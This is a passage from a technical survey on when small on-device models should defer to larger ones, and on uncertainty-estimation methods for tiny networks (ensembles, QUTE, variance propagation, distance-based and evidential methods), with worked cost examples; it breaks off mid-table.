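The right-hand side is the average calibration error. To see why the bound holds, call the threshold $\tau$ and suppose the device accepts an answer it should have deferred. Its confidence $p$ is then at least $\tau$, while $\eta(p)$ is below $\tau$. Accepting gives a loss of $1-\eta(p)$ and deferring would have given $1-\tau$, so the mistake adds a loss of $\tau-\eta(p)$, which is at most $p-\eta(p)$. The same argument works for an answer the device defers but should have accepted. Choosing correctly between accepting and deferring adds no loss, however wrong the confidence is.

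The overconfident model from the ten-recording example comes close to this limit. Its confidence is never below 0.91, so with a threshold of 0.90 the device accepts all ten answers, and the three mistakes give an average loss of 0.30. The ideal device would accept the seven correct answers and defer the other three at a loss of 0.10 each, for an average loss of 0.03. The extra loss is 0.27, just below the average calibration error of 0.29 but above the ten-bin ECE of 0.26, so developers who use a binned ECE in the bound can get a limit that is too low.

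A small extra loss doesn't mean the confidence is useful. The flat model's extra loss is zero, but the device has to defer every recording at an average cost of 0.10.

### The break-even deferral rate

A cascade runs the small model on every input and the large one on some of them. If the small model costs $c_s$ per input, the large one costs $c_l$ and the device defers a share $\rho$, the average running cost is $c_s+\rho c_l$. This is lower than the cost of always using the large model when

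$$c_s+\rho c_l < c_l \iff \rho < 1-\frac{c_s}{c_l}$$

If the small model costs 1 unit per input, the large model costs 10, and the device defers 30% of inputs to the large model, the cascade costs an average of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per input, compared with 10 for the large model alone. The cascade is cheaper as long as the device defers less than 90% of inputs.

An uncertainty estimate that needs several runs of the small model lowers the break-even rate. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) had a language model with 1 billion parameters answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers disagreed. The large model had 12 billion parameters, and they used parameter counts as a stand-in for cost. Ten runs of the small model cost 10 units and one call to the large model costs 12, so the break-even rate is 17%. At a deferral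 rate of 56%, which gave the highest accuracy, the cascade cost 39% more than calling the large model every time. Five runs detected the small model's mistakes about as well, and using five raises the break-even rate to 58%.

Running costs leave out the mistakes. *The Case for Hierarchical Deep Learning Inference at the Network Edge* (2023) counts both for 10,000 small photographs, with each mistake costing 1 and each call costing $\beta$:

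| Policy | Calls | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0 | 3,742 | 3,742 |
| Cascade | 3,550 | 1,648 | 3,550β + 1,648 |
| Large model only | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000β + 500 |

The cascade has the lowest cost when $\beta$ is between about 0.18 and 0.59. Below that range, calls to the larger model cost so little that the device should always make them, and above it the device should use only the small model. These limits apply to one fixed threshold, and developers can widen the range by adjusting the threshold to the cost of a call.

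### Money, delay, energy and disclosure

Real costs come in dollars, seconds and joules, so developers have to convert them into points of error. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a dollar value on each mistake, each second of delay and each abstention, and suggest that privacy could have a price too. Dividing by the cost of a mistake gives the price of a call:

$$d=\frac{\text{fee}+\text{delay}\times\text{value of time}+\text{other costs}}{\text{cost of one mistake}}$$

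Suppose a call to the large model costs one cent and takes three seconds, and the user's time is worth $1 a minute. The delay adds five cents, for a total of six. If a mistake costs $3, the call is worth making only when the large model is more than 2 percentage points likelier to be right (six cents divided by $3), as in the example. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a mistake at about $333, by multiplying a malpractice payout of $500,000 by a 1-in-1,500 chance that the mistake leads to one. The required gain then falls to about 0.02 points, and the threshold for accepting the small model's answer rises to almost the large model's accuracy. The estimate leaves out the harm to the patient, which would push the threshold even closer. If a mistake costs only five cents, the call costs more than the mistake it might prevent, so the device should never defer.

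For battery-powered devices, *Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge* (Moothedath, Champati and Gross, 2023) counts the energy used to send the input and keep the radio on until the answer arrives. Because it can be hard to say how many mistakes a joule is worth, developers can instead limit the share of inputs that the device defers. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, every such limit corresponds to some penalty for each deferral. If a battery allows 5% of recordings to be sent and 5% have a confidence below 0.70, the implied penalty is 1 − 0.08 − 0.70 = 0.22, or 22 points.

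The choice of unit can also change which option is best. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives the example of asking a model several times and taking the majority answer. This multiplies the bill but takes little longer than a single run if the runs happen in parallel.

Sometimes the larger model is too slow to use, even when deferring to it would improve accuracy. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model makes a decision every half second, while the slower reasoning model writes a median of 1,300 tokens (pieces of words) per decision. Deferring 30% of decisions raises accuracy for some of the fast models when the slow one has unlimited time, but deferring that many isn't possible in real time.

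Unlike the other costs, the cost of disclosure can vary greatly between inputs. A photograph of a street sign reveals less than one of a rash. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate rejection cost $c(x)$ for each input $x$, and the same change works for deferral. The photograph of the rash gets a higher deferral cost and therefore a lower confidence threshold for accepting the small model's answer. Disclosure has no market price, so the developers or the user have to choose its cost.

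Without a connection, the device can only accept or abstain, so Chow's rule applies again. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the lowest cost among the available alternatives. The following table assumes that abstaining has a cost of 25 points, for example because a doctor then has to read the trace.

| Situation | Cheapest alternative to accepting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal connection | Deferral, 8 + 2 = 10 points | 0.90 |
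| Slow connection, delay adds 10 points | Deferral, 20 points | 0.80 |
| Sensitive input, disclosure adds 12 points | Deferral, 22 points | 0.78 |
| No connection | Abstention, 25 points | 0.75 |
| No connection, and the device must answer | None | 0 |

When the connection drops, the device should start accepting answers with a confidence between 0.75 and 0.90. This raises the small model's selective risk, because the model hasn't become more reliable. If the penalty for abstaining were only 5 points, perhaps because the wearer can easily record again, the threshold would be 0.95 in every row except the last, and the device would never call the large model.

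Prices and inputs also change during use, so *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold on the device. Moothedath and colleagues note that this is difficult because the device usually doesn't find out whether an answer it accepted was right.

The device needs two thresholds when missing a case costs more than a false alarm, as in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge* (2025). Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case of atrial fibrillation costs 5 and deferral costs 0.10 in total. If the probability of atrial fibrillation is $q$, reporting it has an expected cost of $1-q$ and ruling it out has an expected cost of $5q$. The device should therefore report it when $q$ is at least 0.90, rule it out when $q$ is at most 0.02 and defer to the larger model for values in between.

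### When low confidence is a poor reason to defer

The threshold formula treats the large model's error rate as the same for every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the optimal rule without this assumption. With $\eta_s(x)$ and $\eta_l(x)$ for the chances that the small and large models are right on input $x$, the device should defer when

$$\eta_l(x)-\eta_s(x) > d$$

Deferring to the large model based on a threshold on the small model's confidence can still be optimal if the gain from deferring always grows as the small model's chance of being right falls. The gain does not always grow this way in the following example, where the large model is right 92% of the time overall and each call to it carries a penalty of 2 points.

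| Recording | Share of inputs | Small model right | Large model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trace | 70% | 97% | 98% | 1 point |
| Subtle rhythm | 20% | 75% | 95% | 20 points |
| Loose electrode | 10% | 43% | 44% | 1 point |

Even with perfectly calibrated confidence, a threshold of 0.90 defers both the subtle rhythms and the ruined traces. Deferring is worthwhile only for the subtle rhythms, so a third of the calls are wasted. The small model's answers to the ruined traces aren't good either, and abstaining on those traces, at 25 points, would be better than accepting its answers or deferring.

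Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three such failures with image classifiers:

- The large model may be a specialist. They trained one on every dog photograph in a large collection but on only 2% or 4% of the other photographs. A confidence threshold also sent it photographs without dogs, on which it did badly.
- Labels may be noisy. When they gave random labels to the training images of some classes, neither model could do better than chance on those classes, but the small model's low confidence still triggered calls.
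- The inputs may change. They trained both models with few examples of most classes and tested them with equal numbers of each. The large model coped better with the rare classes, which the small model's confidence didn't reflect.

Even without a specialist or noisy labels, two models often fail on the same inputs. Pishehvar and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty, where both models get the easy questions right and the hardest ones wrong, so deferral helps mainly with the questions in between. In a preliminary sample from PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, both models were wrong on the same 72% of questions. A perfect detector of the small model's mistakes would have sent all of those questions to a larger model that also got them wrong.

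Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, expresses the effect of shared difficulty as a difference between two terms. For a cascade of two models, the accuracy gained by deferring the least confident inputs instead of random ones, averaged over all deferral rates, is

$$A_s(1-A_s)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_s-\tfrac12\bigr)-A_l(1-A_l)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_l-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

$A_s$ and $A_l$ are the accuracies of the small and large models. Both AUROCs use the small model's confidence. $\text{AUROC}_s$ measures how well that confidence predicts whether the small model is correct, and $\text{AUROC}_l$ measures how well it predicts whether the large model is correct. Suppose the accuracies are 70% and 80%, and $\text{AUROC}_s$ is 0.9. The average gain is 6.8 points if $\text{AUROC}_l$ is 0.6 but only 2 points if $\text{AUROC}_l$ is 0.9, although the small model detects its own mistakes equally well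 in both cases. In Bouchard's simulations with an $\text{AUROC}_s$ of 0.9, making the confidence depend more on shared difficulty reduced the gain from 4.5 points to 1.4 on one benchmark and from 3.9 to −1.1 on another, which is worse than deferring at random.

### Estimating the gain from deferring

The optimal rule needs the large model's chance of being right, but calling the large model to find out would defeat the purpose. Jitkrittum and colleagues estimate the gain in advance instead. They run both models on labelled examples and give each example a target:

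$$z=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if only the large model is right}\\ 0 & \text{if both are right or both are wrong}\\ -1 & \text{if only the small model is right}\end{cases}$$

They then train a very small network $g$ to predict $z$ from the small model's output probabilities, and defer when $g(x) > d$. In the example with three kinds of recording, a good $g$ would predict 0.20 for the subtle rhythms and 0.01 for the others, so the device would defer only the subtle rhythms. A variant predicts the large model's confidence and defers when that confidence exceeds the small model's by more than $d$.

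This corrected rule did better than a confidence threshold in all three failure cases, but it isn't always an improvement. If the large model's mistakes are unpredictable from the small model's output, $g$ can only learn their average rate, and the rule becomes a confidence threshold. The extra network can also overfit, as it did when the dog specialist was trained on 8% of the other photographs. Developers also have to collect new targets whenever they replace either model, whereas a confidence threshold needs only a new error rate or calibration.

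Developers can also use the comparison between the models to certify a threshold. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) limits the probability that the device accepts a wrong answer to a question that the stronger model would have got right. The cascade's accuracy can't fall below the stronger model's by more than this probability. Mistakes that both models would make don't count, because deferring would not have prevented them.

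### Why low average uncertainty isn't enough

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 points and a call to the large model costs 1. If the small model is right 95% of the time, with a calibrated confidence of 0.95 on every input, and the large model is right 99% of the time, accepting the small model's answer costs 5 points on average and deferring costs 2, so the device should defer every input. If the small model's confidence is 0.60 and the large model would be right only 61% of the time, both options cost 40 points, so a device that has to give an answer has no reason to defer.

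The average also doesn't show how confidence varies between inputs. Suppose two calibrated models both have an average confidence of 0.90, a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 points, and deferring carries a loss of 10. The first model has a confidence of 0.90 on every input, so accepting and deferring have the same expected loss of 10 points, and using the model saves nothing. The second has a confidence of 1.00 on half the inputs and 0.80 on the rest. The device can accept its answers on the first half with no expected loss and defer the rest, for an average loss of 5 points.

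To decide whether to put a small model in front of a large one, developers can calculate the saving per input compared with always calling the large model:

$$\text{saving}=a\,(r_a+d-R)-s$$

Here $a$ is coverage, $R$ is selective risk, $s$ is the penalty for running the small model, and $r_a$ is the large model's error rate on the inputs that the small model answers. Using the large model's overall error rate for $r_a$ can overstate the saving, because inputs on which the small model is confident are often easy for the large model too. With a coverage of 70%, a selective risk of 5%, and penalties of 2 points for calling the large model and 0.2 points for running the small one, the cascade seems to save 3.3 points per input if developers use the large model's overall error rate of 8%. If the large model's error rate on the inputs that the small model answers is 3%, the cascade loses 0.2 points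 per input, and the device should call the large model every time.

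## Experiments with several predictions per input on small networks

The deferral rules work best when the small model's confidence is close to its true chance of being right, and a single network's softmax confidence often isn't. Using several slightly different networks can give a better estimate. Many sets of weights fit the same training data about equally well. Networks with these different weights tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data, because the data constrains their predictions there. Their predictions are less constrained on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The entropy difference $u$, introduced earlier, is one way to measure it.

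Suppose three networks estimate the probability that a recording shows atrial fibrillation as 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The device's confidence is the average, 0.68, even though each network is at least 80% sure of its own answer. With a threshold of 0.90, the device would defer.

Agreement among the three networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because if a heart disease was absent from the training data, all three may confidently mistake it for the same rhythm.

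### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017, and researchers still use them as the main standard of comparison. The method has three steps:

1. Give $M$ copies of the same network different random starting weights.
2. Train each copy separately on the same data.
3. Run each new input through all $M$ networks and average their probabilities.

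An ensemble of five therefore needs five times the storage and five times the computation of a single network.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced a year earlier, needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one part. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network $T$ times with different parts switched off, and averages the results. This needs no extra storage for weights, but it takes $T$ times the computation. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) mentions a six-layer network that needed as many as 94 passes.

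Dropout can also harm very small networks. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) tested it on a four-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network's F1 score, which balances false alarms and misses, fell from 0.91 to 0.89, and its ECE rose from 1.4% to 7.1%. They attribute this to dropout removing capacity that such a small network needs. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the F1 score of an eight-layer network from 0.83 to 0.87 and lowered its ECE from 4.9% to 1.7%.

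### Ensembles that share their weights

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, stores one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so each member rescales the rows and columns of the shared matrix. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, and four separate copies would have 262,144. BatchEnsemble with four members has 67,584, which is 3% more than a single network.

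The computation doesn't shrink in the same way. A member's output for an input $x$ is

$$W_i x = r_i \circ W(s_i \circ x)$$

Each BatchEnsemble member multiplies $W$ by a differently scaled input, so four members still need about four times the arithmetic. A graphics chip can process them in parallel as one batch. The microcontrollers that Ghanathe and Wilton used lack this parallel processing, so BatchEnsemble would save memory on them but little time.

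Members that share nearly all their weights may also be too similar to disagree. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each method. They tested it on ordinary photographs, heavily corrupted ones and photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The AUROC in the table measures how well uncertainty separated the house numbers from the ordinary photographs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures disagreement between members and is zero if they all give the same probabilities.

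| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | 32.3% | – | 0.89 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.088 | 0.88 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 20.6% | 0.176 | 0.92 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 0.008 | 0.89 |

BatchEnsemble did about as well as the single network. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, its four members had almost identical weights and nearly always chose the same label. Even the deep ensemble, the best of the four methods, had an expected calibration error of over 20% on the corrupted photographs, so a confidence threshold chosen on clean photographs would not have been safe.

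Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached a more favourable conclusion with tables of numbers and time series. In one experiment, they predicted Californian house prices after leaving the most extreme values of two features out of the training data. On these extreme cases, the typical error of a single network rose from about 0.10 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the errors of BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble rose only to about 0.18. BatchEnsemble's members also disagreed more, raising its epistemic uncertainty from 0.001 to 0.073, but the deep ensemble's rose further, to 0.386.

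The type of data may explain part of the conflict. Zamyatin and colleagues also point out that Wen and colleagues, who reported better results on images, used wider networks and trained them for at least three times as long. A developer can check whether the members of a network differ by counting how often two of them choose different labels on unfamiliar inputs. If they almost never do, the extra members add computation with little benefit.

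*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) describes a variant that reduces computation by averaging the members' scaling factors into one network, which needs only one pass. However, this network no longer has separate members whose predictions can be compared to estimate uncertainty.

Ahmed and colleagues, of whom two work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, duplicate only the normalization layers. These layers standardize the values passing through a network and then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

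$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the values, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a 32-layer network, normalization layers hold about 1% of the parameters, so ten members would need about 9% more storage than one. Ahmed and colleagues describe the method as needing a single pass, with the same latency as one network. This holds only if the hardware can process a batch of $M$ copies of the input in parallel; otherwise it has to make $M$ passes.

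With five members, accuracy fell slightly for all five networks tested on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it rose for four of the five, by at most 0.34 percentage points. The largest gain was in forecasts of atmospheric carbon dioxide, where the root-mean-square error fell from 0.112 with one network to 0.094 with five members and 0.092 with ten, an 18% reduction from one network to ten members.

Better predictions did not always come with better uncertainty estimates. The method's error was no higher than a deep ensemble's on eight of ten regression datasets, but its negative log-likelihood was worse on all ten. Ahmed and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the networks to minimize error rather than negative log-likelihood.

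### Ensembles that share their computation

To save time on a chip without parallel processing, the members have to share most of the computation. One way is to run most of the network once and apply several small output layers, or heads, to the result. *probly* (2026), a software toolkit and benchmark, uses ten such heads. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) tested a similar design on ARM Cortex-A processors, a type common in phones, and measured inference 3.4 times as fast as a deep ensemble's on a simple curve-fitting task. The predictions may again lack diversity, because all the heads receive the same features.

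Early-exit ensembles, which Qendro and colleagues introduced in 2021, take predictions from different depths of a network in a single pass. De Jong and colleagues explain that an exit near the input may learn from simpler features than a later one.

The early exits are not accurate enough on their own. In an example from Ghanathe and Wilton, two plain early exits on a small CIFAR-10 network were right 60% and 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the final exit. Early-exit ensembles therefore put large layers at each exit, which added 397,000 parameters in this case.

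A device can also avoid running every network in an ensemble on every input. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) builds on the observation that the device only has to decide whether to accept an answer. If the first network's confidence is far from the threshold on either side, further predictions are unlikely to change that decision. With a threshold of 0.90, for example, the device could run the second network only when the first network's confidence is between 0.80 and 0.97. This saves computation on average, but the device still has to store every network.

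### How QUTE works

QUTE, by Ghanathe and Wilton at the University of British Columbia, uses early exits during training and removes them afterwards, to get the variety of an early-exit ensemble without storing its large exits. They chose early exits partly because these behave like smaller networks. When they compared four network sizes, the smaller networks were less overconfident on corrupted images.

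Training works as follows:

1. Add $K$ output heads at the end of the network and $K$ early exits at evenly spaced points along it. Each head has one early exit as its partner, and both contain a small layer of the same shape.
2. Before each batch of training examples, copy the weights of this layer from each early exit to its partner head.
3. Run the batch, calculate the losses at all exits and heads, and update the whole network. The heads' losses have different weights, starting at 3 and rising by 0.5 per head, so that each head affects the shared network differently.
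4. Copy the early exits' weights again before the next batch. This overwrites what the copied layers in the heads have just learned, but the layers around them gradually adapt to the early exits' weights.
5. For the last 10% of training, freeze the original network and train only the added parts, still copying the weights.

After training, the developers delete the early exits. They also delete the network's original output head, which tends to be overconfident. On the device, an input passes through the shared network once, the $K$ remaining heads each make a prediction, and the device averages them:

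$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y \mid x)$$

For the small CIFAR-10 network, the heads add only 8,200 parameters. When Ghanathe and Wilton trained the same design without copying the weights, it was on average 15% worse at detecting drops in accuracy, so the extra heads alone do not explain the benefit.

### QUTE on microcontrollers

The smaller of the two boards that Ghanathe and Wilton used has 256 KB of storage and 64 KB of working memory, and typically consumes 25 mW. They ran a network that recognizes ten spoken words and the eight-layer network for CIFAR-10. QUTE had two heads, the deep ensemble had two networks, and the early-exit ensemble averaged the predictions from two early exits and the final exit.

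| Design | Size, speech | Time, speech | Size, photographs | Time, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85 KB | 161 ms | 188 KB | 291 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 111 KB | 321 ms | Did not fit | – |
| Early-exit ensemble | 158 KB | 376 ms | Did not fit | – |
| QUTE | 93 KB | 173 ms | 201 KB | 298 ms |

QUTE used 7% to 10% more storage and 2% to 8% more time than the single network. The deep ensemble for photographs exceeded the board's storage by only 1.9 KB, but the early-exit ensemble did so by 270 KB.

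Ghanathe and Wilton describe QUTE as 59% smaller than early-exit ensembles, but this figure refers to parameters. On the larger board, where everything fit, the whole program was 18% smaller for speech and 52% smaller for photographs. Latency fell by an average of 31%, but the reduction was 53% for speech and only 9% for photographs.

The main test was whether falling confidence can reveal that a network has become less accurate, for example because of fog on a camera lens. The device averages the network's confidence over the last 100 predictions and raises an alarm if the average drops below a threshold. An alarm counts as correct if accuracy over those predictions was at least three standard deviations below normal. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if most alarms are correct and most drops in accuracy trigger an alarm.

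| Design | Drop detection, digits | Drop detection, speech | AUROC, digits | AUROC, speech | AUROC, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| QUTE | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

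QUTE detected drops in accuracy best for speech and tied with the early-exit ensemble for digits. Detecting a drop is useful for alerting an engineer to check a sensor, but for a device that defers individual inputs, the relevant measure is AUROC, which was calculated on a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. QUTE's AUROC was much higher than the single network's for digits but only slightly higher for speech.

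Temperature scaling, which adds almost no overhead, can provide part of the gain. On clean digits, it lowered the single network's negative log-likelihood from 0.29 to 0.20, about the same as QUTE's. It did not help with corrupted digits, where the score for detecting drops was 0.47, compared with QUTE's 0.63. Under simulated fog, a temperature-scaled version of QUTE trained without copied weights had a median confidence of 0.99, while QUTE's was 0.51.

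The deep ensemble might have done better with more members. Based on the sizes and times for two networks, a five-network ensemble for speech would take up about 191 KB and need 0.8 seconds to process each one-second clip. It would fit on the small board but leave little time for anything else. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) consider methods with several passes impractical on such hardware, and in *SNAP-UQ* they propose a single-pass method without an ensemble.

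On a network too big for either board, which classified photographs into 200 classes, QUTE had an ECE of 28%, compared with 3% for the early-exit ensemble. Adding heads to QUTE helped only up to a point, because training for all the exits at once disturbed the shared network. Negative log-likelihood was best with eight heads and slightly worse with ten.

These experiments are good evidence of which design gives the best confidence estimates for a given amount of memory and time, because the designs share a base network and run on the same boards. They are weaker evidence of how QUTE would behave in real use. For speech, Ghanathe and Wilton corrupted the clips with 11 digital effects, such as noise and filters that remove some frequencies. A blocked microphone or an unfamiliar accent could reduce accuracy without reducing confidence in the same way.

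### Eight techniques on pulse signals

Recordings from real wearables avoid some of the problems with simulated corruption. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight techniques on pulse signals, which watches measure by shining light into the skin. The study is part of QUMPHY, a European measurement project, whose *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) gives the full results.

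One task was to detect atrial fibrillation in 25-second recordings from a wrist-worn device. The deep ensemble had five members, and Monte Carlo dropout used 50 passes. The table shows ECE for the larger of two networks, over all test recordings and separately for people with and without the condition.

| Method | All recordings | Without atrial fibrillation | With atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|
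| Single network | 9.8% | 4.2% | 19.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.7% | 6.0% | 13.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 7.4% | 1.3% | 18.6% |
| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 7.5% | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| Deep ensemble with isotonic regression | 5.0% | 18.2% | 26.4% |

A different method did best in each column. Isotonic regression gave the ensemble the lowest overall ECE but the highest ECE in both groups. With the smaller network, Monte Carlo dropout with isotonic regression had the lowest overall ECE, at 4.8%.

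The separate ECE figures for recordings with and without atrial fibrillation can both be high even when a model is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose a model rules out atrial fibrillation in 100 recordings, each with a confidence of 0.80, and is right about 80 of them. Its overall ECE is zero. But it is right about all 80 recordings without atrial fibrillation and wrong about all 20 with it, so the ECE is 20% in the first group and 80% in the second. High figures in both groups therefore don't prove that isotonic regression made the calibration worse.

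The small number of patients is another limitation. The test set contained over 15,000 recordings, but they came from 24 people, only five of whom did not have atrial fibrillation.

Monte Carlo dropout with fifty passes was also slow. On a single core of a laptop processor, it took 3.0 seconds per recording with the larger network, compared with 0.035 seconds for a single prediction. QUMPHY describes 3.0 seconds as fast enough for nearly continuous monitoring, but did not measure the time on a wearable.

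The other task was to estimate blood pressure, and the ranking of the methods depended on whether the patient also appeared in the training data. For patients who did, Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest average error in systolic pressure with the larger network, 8.4 mmHg, compared with 8.6 for the deep ensemble and 9.3 for a single network. For new patients, the errors were 12.5, 12.3 and 12.4 mmHg respectively, so making several predictions per input hardly helped.

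The method with the best uncertainty estimates also differed between familiar and new patients. Developers can train a single network to predict a range of likely values directly, then rescale that range on a calibration set. For familiar patients, this network's estimates of its error sizes were off by about 3% on average, compared with 10% for the deep ensemble. For new patients, they were off by 11%, compared with 4% for the ensemble. QUMPHY suggests that the 45 people in the calibration set may have differed too much from those in the test set, and draws no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients.

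## Experiments with one prediction per input on small networks

A device that runs on about a milliwatt often lacks the energy for repeated predictions. Lamaakal and colleagues measured 6.0 millijoules for one prediction by a small speech network on an ultra-low-power microcontroller. At an average of 1 mW, a device could make at most one such prediction every six seconds, even if its sensor and radio used no energy. An ensemble of five such networks could give one answer every 30 seconds, and Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes could give one every five minutes.

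Software can also limit which uncertainty methods a device can run. *A cascade framework for on-device uncertainty-aware event detection on microcontrollers* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) omits Monte Carlo dropout from its comparison mainly because TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common library for running networks on microcontrollers, typically doesn't support dropout after training. Single-pass methods avoid both problems by estimating uncertainty from one run of one network.

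### Carrying a variance through the layers

Variance propagation calculates a mean and a variance for every value inside the network, instead of running the random passes of Monte Carlo dropout. The mean and variance estimate the average and spread that many dropout passes would produce. Qendro and colleagues developed a version for convolutional networks on edge devices in 2021.

Suppose that input $j$ to a layer has mean $m_j$ and variance $v_j$, and that dropout keeps it with probability $q$. If the inputs are independent, a neuron with weights $w_j$ and bias $b$ has

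$$\text{mean} = b + \sum_j w_j\,q\,m_j, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_j w_j^2\,\bigl[q\,v_j + q(1-q)\,m_j^2\bigr]$$

An input with a fixed value of 2 and a 0.8 chance of staying on, for example, contributes a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.64 if its weight is 1. At the output, a large variance lowers the confidence. For a yes-or-no label whose raw score has mean $m$ and variance $v$, a standard approximation is

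$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if the variance is zero, but only 0.79 if the variance is 10.

This takes roughly twice the arithmetic of an ordinary pass, because each layer needs one multiplication by the weights for the means and another by the squared weights for the variances. Its weak point is that it assumes neurons vary independently, while two neurons that respond to the same edge in a photograph rise and fall together. If each has a variance of 1 and they are perfectly correlated, the true variance is 4 when the next layer adds them and 0 when it subtracts one from the other, but the calculation gives 2 in both cases.

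Even a perfect calculation could only match Monte Carlo dropout, which made calibration worse on Ghanathe and Wilton's four-layer digit network.

### Distance from the training data

Distance and density methods are meant to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. They check whether an input's features, the values the network computes just before its output layer, lie near the features of training examples.

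DUQ (van Amersfoort et al., 2020) stores a centre for each class and bases its confidence on how close an input is to the nearest one. SNGP (Liu et al., 2020) replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the training data. DDU (Mukhoti et al.) keeps the ordinary softmax and fits a bell-shaped density to each class's features after training, and a low density indicates an unfamiliar input.

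None of this works if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same features. Suppose a network learns to distinguish atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm only by how regular the beats are. If a disease changes the shape of each beat but not the timing, a recording of it gets the same features as a recording of a healthy heart, so the distance between them is zero. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the network to separate the classes in its training data.

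The features therefore need a constraint that keeps different inputs apart. DUQ penalizes features that react too little or too much to changes in the input. SNGP and DDU rely on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Spectral normalization limits how far the weights can stretch their input. If it ensures that $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the change in $x$, with $c$ below 1, then

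$$\|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\ge\; \|x-x'\| - \|g(x)-g(x')\| \;\ge\; (1-c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

With $c = 0.5$, two inputs stay at least half as far apart after one such layer and at least an eighth as far apart after three.

Small networks often can't meet these conditions. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) points out that DDU requires residual connections, which rules out many architectures, and that DUQ can multiply a small network's parameters by ten. A network that shrinks its input quickly to save memory also can't preserve every distance, even with residual connections.

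A version that needs fewer resources measures the distance to each class's average features without constraining the features. In their SNAP-UQ experiments, Lamaakal and colleagues estimate that this takes about 5 KB for ten classes and two layers. With thresholds chosen to catch 90% of the inputs during drops in accuracy, softmax confidence gave false alarms on 6.4% of clean speech inputs and the unconstrained distance on 5.7%, a small improvement.

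### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them. For $K$ classes it produces the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution. They work like counts of evidence, with 1 meaning no evidence for a class. If $\alpha_0$ is their sum, the probability of class $k$ and the uncertainty are

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}$$

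With three heart rhythms, the network could produce any of the following:

| Parameters | Highest probability | $u$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
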